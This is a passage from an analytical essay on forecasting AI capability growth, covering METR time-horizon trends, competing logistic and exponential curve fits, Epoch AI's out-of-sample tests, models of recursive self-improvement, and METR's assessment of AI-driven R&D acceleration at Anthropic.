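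The other reanalysis concerns errors in the human times. METR's method treats each task's human time as exact, even if it comes from a few attempts or an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons and doubling times with this uncertainty included. The intervals around the horizons widened by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

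The horizons themselves are less certain. If the contractors as a group were faster or slower than the right comparison group by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Including failed attempts as well as successful ones raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. An increase makes sense, because a task that many people fail is probably harder than the successful attempts alone would indicate.

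In the forecast from Opus 4.5, a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which moves every date by about 157 days at the middle rate. A 10% error in the doubling time moves the work-month date by 65 days and the work-year date by 112. Including failed attempts would bring both dates forward by 47 to 73 days. These shifts are all small compared with the gap between forecasts that use doubling times of 196 and 89 days, so for these targets, the years a forecaster uses to measure growth matter more than how accurately METR timed its contractors.

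Stronger contractors may have worked on the harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR. If so, the hardest tasks would take an average contractor longer than the recorded times, and the estimated horizons of the best models are too low. Correcting this would shorten the doubling time, which an error common to all the tasks would not affect.

### Why no length of task is human level

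The time horizon has no natural value for the human baseline. The scale defines a task's length by how long people take, so people can do tasks of any length if they have enough time. An AI system that matched them at every length would have an unlimited horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. One could calculate a horizon for the contractors from their failures, as for AI agents, but the result would depend partly on how long they were willing to keep trying. Forecasters therefore choose a milestone, such as a horizon of a month or a year.

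The milestone also means less than it seems to. METR uses "long task" to mean a single piece of work that is hard to split up, such as finding the faults in a complex system where each repair reveals another problem. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, so an AI system could do a thousand hours of useful work while its horizon was one hour. A company might automate a large part of a job long before AI could do a year-long project.

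METR explains that an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a professional's daily work, which relies on knowledge of the project built up over months and often involves other people. METR's test tasks, by contrast, have clear instructions and are scored automatically. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, although they improved at a similar pace on both.

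Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some field is a hundredth of its horizon in software, it needs 6.6 more doublings to reach the same milestone there, which would take almost two and a half years at 131 days per doubling. The date of parity in "all jobs" would therefore depend on the slowest field that a forecaster includes.

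*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style 80% horizons, which Naam estimated from models' ECI scores, with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. For the same models, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as those for work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those for work at Google. For the best models available on September 1, 2026, the METR-style estimate was 26.7 hours, while Naam's central estimates were about 12 minutes for work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

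These ratios are uncertain, partly because METR didn't measure the longer horizons directly. The 80% threshold is also demanding for real work. One objection Naam discusses is that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no AI system, however capable, could have an 80% horizon.

If the ratio stayed at 33, AI would reach each milestone on real work about five doublings later than on METR's tasks, a delay of 22 months at 131 days per doubling. Naam argues that the ratio is increasing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. If so, AI's horizon also grows more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks, and the delay gets longer with every doubling.

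## Whether the measured growth is exponential

A forecaster who extends past doublings to a work-month or a work-year assumes that growth will stay exponential. Past doublings are weak evidence for that, because growth that will level off looks almost exponential until it nears its ceiling.

### Why early data don't reveal a ceiling

The formula for a logistic curve with a ceiling K is

A(t) = K/(1 + exp(−r(t − m)))

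where m is the turning point. Capability then stands at half the ceiling, and the yearly gains, which had been growing, start to shrink. Long before m, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1. Dropping the 1 leaves

A(t) ≈ K·exp(−rm)·exp(rt)

This is ordinary exponential growth from a starting level of K·exp(−rm). Early data can therefore determine r and the product K·exp(−rm), but not K and m separately. Doubling the ceiling K and moving the turning point m one doubling time later leaves the product unchanged, so the early curve is almost the same.

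The logistic curve falls short of the exponential by exactly the fraction A/K, the share of the ceiling already reached. The shortfall is 1% at a hundredth of the ceiling, 10% at a tenth and 50% at the turning point. The growth rate, r(1 − A/K), falls by the same fraction. If the early doubling time was 207 days, the figure that Kwa and colleagues measured, and the ceiling is ten times the present level, the doubling time would now be 230 days. That is still inside their interval of 166 to 240 days, so the trend would look exponential even though capability was only 3.3 doublings below the ceiling.

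### Which curves fit the time horizons

Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential curve accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons, while a straight line in minutes and a hyperbolic curve both fitted poorly. They did not try more complicated curves, because they had only 12 frontier models and extra parameters would probably have matched the noise. They thought it essentially impossible to predict from such data whether or when horizons would level off.

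METR gives two reasons for not using a logistic curve. The first is that it fits poorly, since growth in time horizons has shown no sign of slowing. That isn't quite right, because a logistic curve with a distant ceiling fits as well as an exponential. The second, better reason is that when all the data lie on the left side of the curve, small changes in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

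Later data have not settled whether the growth is exponential. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, the exponential trend since 2019 fitted slightly less well than before. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves of AI ability over time to the enlarged set, measuring ability on a scale like the logarithm of the horizon. One is a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon. Two can bend upwards, and the fourth levels off. All four fit past results almost equally well. The straight line reaches a horizon of 125 years of human work in mid-2032, and the two curves that can bend upwards reach it in late 2029 and mid-2030. The curve that levels off almost never reaches even a month.

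The same analysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The data hardly changed the range of dates the analyst had assumed at the start, so they contained almost no information about when, or whether, such a singularity would occur. Early data are therefore a poor basis for predicting runaway growth, as they are for predicting ceilings.

Kwa and colleagues expect growth to become faster than exponential if AI ever matches experts at tasks of every length, because its horizon would then be infinite. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares AI models with the reliability of METR's contractors instead of a fixed 50% success rate, and finds that faster-than-exponential growth fits better on that measure. The comparison depends on how often the contractors failed, which is an unreliable standard. Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon of only about 1.5 hours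 for contractors who were paid for up to eight hours per task, and thought it artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged them to guess or give up early.

### A logistic fit with its turning point in the past

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania challenged METR's conclusion with METR's own data. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and found an inflection point on June 6, 2025. If that was right, growth in AI's time horizon had already begun to slow.

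They also proposed an explanation. In their second model, a horizon is the product of two abilities:

h = c·B(t)·(1 + g·R(t))

B is the ability of the basic language model, and R is the contribution of reasoning, which counts only for models trained to reason at length before they answer. The constants c and g set the size of each contribution. In the main version, B and R each follow a separate logistic curve. The fitted turning points were November 21, 2024 for basic ability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. According to this model, basic ability was levelling off when reasoning was added and kept overall growth going, and progress will stall without another breakthrough of similar size.

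Ge and colleagues support this with a theorem about the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced turning points. The product grows exponentially before the first turning point, more slowly between the first and the last, and then levels off. But in the theorem the growth rate can only fall. With five curves, the logarithm of the product at first rises five times as fast as that of a single curve, then about four times as fast after the first turning point, and about three times as fast after the second. Measured horizons have instead grown faster since 2023. The fitted model can reproduce this speed-up because its reasoning factor stays at 1 until reasoning models appear, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

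The researchers compared the curves by their mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and measured horizons. Its square root gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27.37 | 5.2 |
| Basic ability × reasoning, both logistic | 203.69 | 14.3 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18.4 |
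| Basic ability × reasoning, both flexible splines | 511.80 | 22.6 |
| Basic ability × reasoning, both exponential | 2,874.67 | 53.6 |

The single logistic curve has by far the lowest error, but the figures reflect how each curve was fitted as much as its shape. The model in the last row becomes a single exponential when g is close to zero, so with the best choice of constants its error could not be noticeably larger than that of METR's curve. Its error is more than eight times as large because the researchers chose the constants by how well the model predicted success and failure on individual tasks. METR chose its curve to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and only the single logistic was fitted to minimise the error shown in the table. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit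 it.

### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

Measuring errors in minutes gives the newest models nearly all the influence over the fitted curve. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds. A curve that puts it at one minute is wrong by a factor of 30, but adds less than 1 to the sum of squared errors. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes, so a curve that misses it by only 10% adds 188, about 200 times as much. Measuring errors in logarithms instead makes the miss on GPT-2 count more than a thousand times as much as the one on GPT-5.

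The years in which horizons rose from seconds to minutes therefore have almost no effect on a curve fitted to horizons in minutes. The fit depends mostly on the last half-dozen models, whose horizons rose from about 40 minutes in December 2024 by a fairly steady number of minutes per month. A logistic curve fits these models well because its middle is nearly straight.

Giving recent models more weight has some merit, since a forecast starts from them and the growth rate may have changed, but fitting the curve in minutes is a poor way to do it. The errors in METR's estimates are roughly proportional to the horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, the interval ran from about half the estimate to more than twice it. Least squares in minutes gives a five-minute error the same weight for every model, so the fit must have the smallest percentage errors at the longest horizons, which METR knows least precisely.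 Fitting the logarithms of the horizons suits proportional errors better.

### What happened to the plateau

Later models can test the single logistic curve, because its ceiling is twice its height at the turning point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's estimates from that summer as 92 minutes for o3 (released in April), 110 for xAI's Grok 4 (July) and 137 for GPT-5 (August). Interpolating between o3 and Grok 4 gives about 103 minutes on June 6, which puts the ceiling at about 206 minutes, or just under three and a half hours. Using Kwa and colleagues' figure of 110 minutes for o3 would raise the ceiling only to about 220.

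Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart on December 19, 2025, exceeded that level before the preprint was posted on February 9, 2026. Its horizon on METR's original tasks was about 290 minutes, 40% above the ceiling. A single estimate with such a wide interval would not have been enough to reject the curve.

The next test came on February 20, when METR added Claude Opus 4.6. Its horizon, after a later correction, was about 12 hours, three and a half times the ceiling. But METR measured Opus 4.6 on the enlarged set of tasks, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it at about 5.3 hours. The horizon of Opus 4.6 was still more than twice the adjusted ceiling, but the lower end of its interval was also 5.3 hours. METR also found that most reasonable changes to its statistical model would lower recent 50% horizons, although generally not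 below their intervals.

A count of tasks, which requires no fitted curve, supports the same conclusion. According to Cotra, the test set had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

By November 2026, the best models could do tasks that take people about a work week, so the plateau at three to five hours did not happen. A work week is 40 hours, more than seven times even the adjusted ceiling. METR had changed its tasks again, but no plausible difference between the task sets would account for a factor of seven.

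The forecast from the model with two abilities held up a little longer. According to Ge and colleagues, the model gives nearly the same horizons as METR's exponential until July 2026, then falls below it. If GPT-5's horizon had doubled every 196 days, METR's long-run rate, it would have reached about 12 hours by November 20, or 19 hours with the 55% adjustment. By then, actual horizons were above METR's old exponential and even further above the two-ability model's curve, which was predicted to level off.

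These results leave open whether growth will level off later. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours is only 4% below an exponential at 40 hours. The researchers fitted their curve to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to make a forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. The paper's title became less cautious when it went to ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The fitted curve's failure is good evidence for the more modest claim that such forecasts are fragile. Its typical error on past data was five minutes, yet within a year models had exceeded its ceiling several times over. METR's long-run exponential, which had fitted the data well, also turned out to be too slow.

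### How long a trend can be expected to last

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay that recounts the failure of this forecast, accepts that all exponential growth ends but argues that this doesn't help anyone predict when. Forecasters have often expected a trend to flatten soon after they wrote. Official projections repeatedly expected this of solar power growth, year after year, and UN projections expected it of falling birth rates.

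Lindy's law is the essay's suggested default for people who don't understand what drives a trend. Its median forecast is that the trend will continue for as long as it has already lasted. In the version the essay uses, a trend that has lasted *a* years has a chance of *x*/(*a* + *x*) of ending within the next *x* years. If the AI trend began in 2019 and has lasted seven years, the chance that it ends within two more is 2/9, or 22%.

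That result depends on when the trend began. If the present trend is the faster one that started with reasoning models in September 2024, it had lasted about two and a quarter years by December 2026, and the chance that it ends within two more years is 47%. Lindy's law is also meant for cases where nothing else is known, but forecasters know something about what drives AI progress, such as how much computing power companies are building. The law is a reasonable check on confident claims that growth is about to stop, but it's a weak basis for forecasting a date.

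### Epoch AI's test on unseen results

Fitting curves to data they haven't seen is impossible, but a forecaster can hide the later data and check how well each curve would have predicted them. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from the machine-learning test WeirdML V2

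The researchers tried eight curves on each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. Another was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third was a line that could bend once, at whatever date fitted best. The other five curved upwards by different amounts, and the steepest was hyperbolic. The time horizons were expressed as logarithms, so a straight line fitted to them meant that the horizon in minutes grew exponentially.

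For time horizons, the researchers first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024, predicted the time horizons of all later models and recorded the errors. They then added the next model, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this until they reached the end of the data. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. They also checked whether leaving out a single model, or a block of the data, would have changed the ranking.

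The two separate lines gave the best predictions across the first three measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the upward curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the results show an acceleration but not an exact growth rate.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its scores best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on that setting. The researchers also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so they could easily have missed a change. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is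 harder to check.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of errors on data already used to fit the curves, but it has two limits. The people who divided the models into reasoning and other models already knew that reasoning models had done well, so part of the division's success is hindsight. The study also tested for acceleration and can't rule out a ceiling, because none of its eight curves levels off. Two of them could have shown a slowdown, as a second line with a lower slope.

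For time horizons, the result is two successive exponentials instead of one. *METR Time Horizons* describes the same break as growth of about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of companies' computing spending. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, when time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year.

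The easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found among short tasks is unlikely to have caused the break. If it had, growth should have slowed once horizons passed 30 minutes.

### AI history as a series of waves

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, expected a slowdown on the basis of a much longer record. They counted the well-known AI systems that researchers had built since 1950, year by year up to 2023, and described the running total as a sum of logistic curves:

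L(t) = a0 + Σ ai/(1 + exp(−(t − mi)/wi))

Each wave i has its own ceiling ai, turning point mi and width wi. The fit has three waves, with turning points in 1957, 1993 and 2024 and ceilings of 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. The three-wave curve accounts for 99.96% of the variation in the total, compared with 98.5% for a single logistic and 94.5% for an exponential.

The researchers concluded that the present wave was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental innovation started another. A count of AI papers from 2008 to 2023 gave a similar turning point, in late 2024. The researchers inferred that a technological singularity was unlikely in the foreseeable future.

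Three waves need ten parameters, which makes the close fit less impressive. The third ceiling is also uncertain, like any ceiling estimated from early data. The last count is from 2023, before the estimated turning point, and the ceiling is more than twice as high as any total in the data. The researchers' separate fits for universities, companies and collaborations between them show how uncertain the ceiling is. For 2023, the three fits add up to about 770 systems, the same as the fit for all systems together. But their ceilings add up to about 1,250, while the ceiling for all systems together is about 1,740, almost 40% higher.

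A bigger difficulty is that the number of AI systems doesn't measure what they can do. Early in the third wave, the count doubled about every three years, while METR's time horizons doubled every seven months or less. The number of new systems could level off while each one became far more capable.

The forecast also depends on leaving out a fourth wave. Across the first three waves, each ceiling was at least four times the one before, so the total kept rising over the long run even though every wave levelled off. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the similar example of the airspeed record, which rose as jets replaced propellers and then stalled when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology. The researchers expect another wave to begin before the third is over, but their model, which can describe how a wave ends, has no way to predict when a new one will start.

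### What a different curve does to the parity date

A break in slope moves the parity date in proportion to the distance left. If the growth rate changes from r1 to r2 when capability stands at A1, the date moves by

ln(H/A1) × (1/r2 − 1/r1)

or the number of doublings left times the change in the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. A work-month was about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years. Doubling the doubling time would add another 4.8 years.

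A ceiling K at or below the human baseline rules out parity. A higher one delays it, compared with the exponential, by

ln((K − A0)/(K − H))/r

If the starting level is far below the ceiling, a ceiling at twice the human baseline delays parity by about one doubling time. A ceiling 1% above the baseline delays it by nearly seven. A ceiling therefore either delays parity slightly or prevents it altogether, unless it lies in a narrow range just above the baseline.

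The table applies both formulas to a horizon of 40 hours on November 20, 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months unless stated.

| Future growth | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| Doubling time lengthens at once to 7 months | February 2028 | March 2030 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 4,000 hours | July 2027 | November 2028 |
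| Logistic with a ceiling of 1,000 hours | July 2027 | Never |

A slowdown to the old doubling time would be noticeable within a year. The lower ceiling, 1,000 hours, would be much harder to detect. Even when the horizon reached a work-month, the doubling time would have lengthened only from 3.6 months to 4.3. At a horizon of about 40 hours, growth would be 4% below the exponential with a ceiling of 1,000 hours and 1% below it with a ceiling of 4,000. METR's estimates for the best models are uncertain by a factor of two or more, so they can't show whether the horizon will reach a work-year in 2028 or never reach it.

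## What happens when AI speeds up its own development

Growth can depart from the exponential by levelling off or through a lasting speed-up. AI that helps to improve AI could cause such a speed-up. In Kendiukhov's model, this help begins on the parity date. Until then, a human engineer of fixed intelligence I does all the work, and AI capability A grows at the constant rate r = kI. Once A reaches I, AI is the better engineer and takes over.

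### After parity in Kendiukhov's model

Putting A in the engineer's place turns dA = kIA dt into

dA = kA² dt

Dividing by A² and adding up the small steps from parity, where A = I, gives 1/I − 1/A = kt, with t now counted in years since parity. Since kI = r, this means that

A(t) = I/(1 − rt)

The denominator falls to zero, and A becomes infinite, when t = 1/r. With an r of 0.462, that is 2.16 years after parity, or just over 12 years from 2019. AI reaches twice the human level 1.08 years after parity, ten times after 1.95 years and a hundred times after 2.14. The growth rate, kA, still equals r on the parity date and rises continuously from there.

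The equation assumes that the growth rate is proportional to the engineer's intelligence. Kendiukhov also considers dA = kAⁿ dt, in which the growth rate depends on intelligence to the power n − 1. The same steps then give

(I^(1−n) − A^(1−n))/(n − 1) = kt

If n is greater than 1, A^(1−n) shrinks to zero as A goes to infinity. The growth rate at parity is r = kI^(n−1), so the wait from parity to infinity is

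t = 1/((n − 1)r)

The wait is 4.3 years for n = 1.5, where the growth rate depends on the square root of intelligence, and 1.1 years for n = 3, where it depends on the square. As n falls towards 1, the wait grows without limit, and at n = 1 growth is exponential.

Both figures use a k refitted to the measured growth rate. Keeping k at 0.0046 would give one wait of 43 years and another of four days.

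A weaker dependence on intelligence avoids the infinity altogether. If the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A, then dA = k ln(A) A dt, and ln A itself grows exponentially at rate k. Capability is then an exponential of an exponential:

A(t) = exp(ln I · exp(kt))

The logarithmic version stays finite at every date. For its growth rate to equal r at parity, k must be 0.1, which makes the growth rate double about every seven years. When the n = 2 version reaches infinity, the logarithmic version has reached about three times the human level. Unlike the others, it depends on the unit of capability. Kendiukhov sets A to 1 at the start, so ln A is 4.6 at parity. If A were 1 at the human level instead, ln A would be zero at parity and growth would stop there.

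### Random variation

Kendiukhov then adds random shocks to the second stage:

dA = kA² dt + σA² dW

Here dW is a small shock, as likely to be negative as positive, and σ sets the size of the shocks. With k at 0.05, growth without shocks reaches infinity after 25 periods. In simulations with σ also at 0.05, explosive growth came after about 26 periods in one run, 85 in another and 180 in a third, and in some runs it didn't come within the 200 periods simulated. With k at 0.01 and σ at 0.1, explosive growth may not come in any reasonable time, though it would take 100 periods without shocks. High volatility can also make hyperbolic growth look exponential.

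By a standard result for processes of this form, A never becomes infinite if σ is above zero, however small. Once A exceeds k/σ², the shocks pull its typical path down faster than the growth pushes it up. That level is 20 in the first set of simulations and 1 in the second. The simulated explosions are therefore very large but finite spikes. Kendiukhov accepts that capability does not mathematically reach infinity in these cases, but argues that a large enough explosion would have the same practical effect.

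Shocks can prevent the infinity here because they can destroy capability and they grow with A. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead lets improvements arrive at random times but never allows capability to fall. Randomness then changes when the explosion happens but not whether it does. Ruling out falls in capability seems closer to how AI develops, since a company whose new model turns out worse can keep using the old one.

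### Help before parity

The model's least realistic assumption is that AI contributes nothing to its own development until it reaches the human level, and then does everything. Kendiukhov concedes that acceleration could begin earlier, because AI might be better than people at designing AI or computers while still less intelligent in general. People and AI working together might also do better than either alone, as they have in chess.

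Suppose that AI's intelligence simply adds to the engineer's from the beginning, so that dA = k(I + A)A dt. The growth rate is 1% above r at the start, 10% above it when A is a tenth of the human level, and twice r at parity. With a gap of 100, parity comes after

ln(101/2)/r ≈ 8.5 years

instead of 10. Capability becomes infinite after ln(101)/r, which is also about 10 years, so the singularity arrives almost exactly when the fixed-rate formula predicts parity. A forecaster would have little warning, because the growth rate stays within 10% of r for the first 4.8 years.

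The fixed-rate formula gives too late a date for parity if AI raises the growth rate, r, before then. The size of the error depends on when the forecaster measured r. A rate measured after AI had begun to speed up its own development already includes part of the effect, so adjusting for the full effect would count that part twice.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for this effect at a leading AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified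 tasks about twice as fast as before, though a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

Accounts of the report differ on which period "before" refers to. AP (2026) compared the present pace with the pace "a year ago", and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the past year with the twelve months before it. Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, both give a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. Progress had already sped up for most of those 19 months, after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so on that baseline Anthropic's recent pace is twice that of an already fast period.

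The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the index has gained 1.9 times as many points a year as it did during the baseline period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

The figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In the first case, some of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

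A single jump could also look like acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone would fit a one-off jump at Claude Mythos, with the old rate of progress before and after it. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Those scores also helped raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR's own time horizons show no such doubling of the pace. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the longest horizon doubled every 113 days. At twice that pace, it would have grown from 320 minutes in November 2025 to about 450 hours a year later, but the best models had reached about 40 hours. At 1.4 times the old pace, it would have reached about 120 hours, which is closer to the measured value. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks during the year and the horizon is for the best model from any company, but it favours the lower estimates.

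METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration is harder to check. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the speed-up, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the people who saw all of it remained very uncertain.

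Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up were already close to a factor of 2 in the summer. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts the company's public August report, where it described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of 2, with the private version, where it called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

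### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. If training computation grows no faster than before, the whole speed-up has to come from better software. If software supplied half of the earlier progress, it must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this software speed-up.

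In Cotra's model, as in Tadepalli's, software progress depends on both research labour and computation for experiments. If the two have equal weight and computation is fixed, the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so making software improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which happens sooner when progress is faster. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about ten times the labour, roughly in line with the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

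A tenfold gain here means researchers do everything ten times as fast, which helps more than having ten times as many researchers. Cotra writes that if the gain keeps growing with capability, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Squaring the software speed-up also magnifies any error in METR's estimate. The table applies Cotra's steps to METR's range, without the allowance for ideas getting harder to find, and assumes that software supplied half of the earlier progress. It then shows how long a 100-fold gap would take to close if Kendiukhov's 18-month doubling time shortened by the same factor.

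| Speed-up in capability | Source of the figure | Speed-up in software | Gain in labour | Years to parity (10.0 at the old rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest alternative analysis | 1.2 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| 1.4 | All developers | 1.8 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 1.9 | Main estimate | 2.8 | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| 2.9 | Highest alternative analysis | 4.8 | 23 | 3.4 |

The gain in labour varies 16-fold across the table, while the time to parity varies less than threefold. A parity forecast depends only on the speed-up in capability, so most of the uncertainty in Cotra's argument does not affect it.

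AI appears to have helped this much while it was still a poor independent researcher. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. This is an early result for one technique, but together with METR's finding, it suggests that acceleration began well before AI reached parity in research, a possibility Kendiukhov allowed for.

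### Whether the speed-up will feed itself

If AI doubles the growth rate r once, growth is still exponential and the remaining time to parity halves. An intelligence explosion requires r to keep rising as capability rises, so that the exponent n is greater than 1.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. A moderate rise in capability produced a large gain in research labour, and the extra labour sped up progress even though computation grew no faster than before. That counts against the view that a shortage of computation for experiments makes extra labour nearly useless. But the shortage could still become serious later, and researchers may only be able to discover some better algorithms in larger training runs.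 Davidson concludes that it "could go either way".

Li and colleagues write n − 1 as how strongly progress responds to more research labour minus how quickly ideas get harder to find. Their central estimates of 1.40 and 1.01, taken from a working paper by Chan and colleagues, give an n of 1.39. An explosion requires the ratio of the first quantity to the second to exceed 1, and a 90% interval for that ratio runs from 0.73 to 2.09. An illustrative distribution that Li and colleagues matched to this interval gives a 74% chance that the ratio exceeds 1.

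### Google DeepMind's steady index

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate although AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and organisational investment.

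In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors.

Both statements can be true, because AI can make a real contribution that barely shows in an index. Under Cotra's assumptions, AI that raised researchers' output by 50% would make software improve 22% faster but capability grow only 11% faster, which would be hard to distinguish from a steady rate. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement to support his remark, so the October figures are better evidence about pace. They are also a reason not to apply Anthropic's doubling to the whole industry.

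### How many improvements it takes to detect acceleration

Li and colleagues worked out how soon an observer could tell runaway growth from steady growth. In their model, each improvement multiplies capability by a fixed factor. Under steady growth, improvements arrive at a constant average rate. Under runaway growth, each improvement also makes the next arrive sooner on average. The observer sees exactly when every improvement arrives and decides once which kind of growth is occurring, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

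The table shows their results for accelerating growth, with an n of 1.39 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. It gives the average time to a decision and the average time left before the explosion.

| Effect of each improvement on capability | Improvements needed | Months until the decision | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% increase | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% increase | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
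| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold increase | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

An observer gets more warning when improvements are smaller, despite needing to see more of them. The strength of the evidence grows with the cube of the number of improvements, because the arrival rates under the two hypotheses keep moving apart. If improvements are eight times smaller, the observer needs only about four times as many for the same strength of evidence. They arrive about eight times as often, so this takes about half the time.

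Real observers would do worse, because the test assumes that they know the initial rate and how quickly it would rise, and that acceleration begins with the first improvement. Li and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that observers who had to estimate the initial rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. People outside an AI company usually see only its released models, each of which combines many improvements, so they are closer to the bottom of the table than the top. METR's access to internal data helps, but its comparison of two periods is an easier test. It can show that progress became faster after October 2025, but the explosion hypothesis also requires progress to keep getting faster.

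### Why a fixed delay prevents infinity

In Kendiukhov's second stage, every improvement immediately makes AI better at engineering. In practice, a company has to train and deploy a new model before the model can do research. Li and colleagues prove that if training and deployment take a fixed time D, capability never becomes infinite at a finite date, however short D is.

The same reasoning works for Kendiukhov's equation if the engineer is the version of AI from D years earlier:

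dA = kA(t − D)A(t) dt

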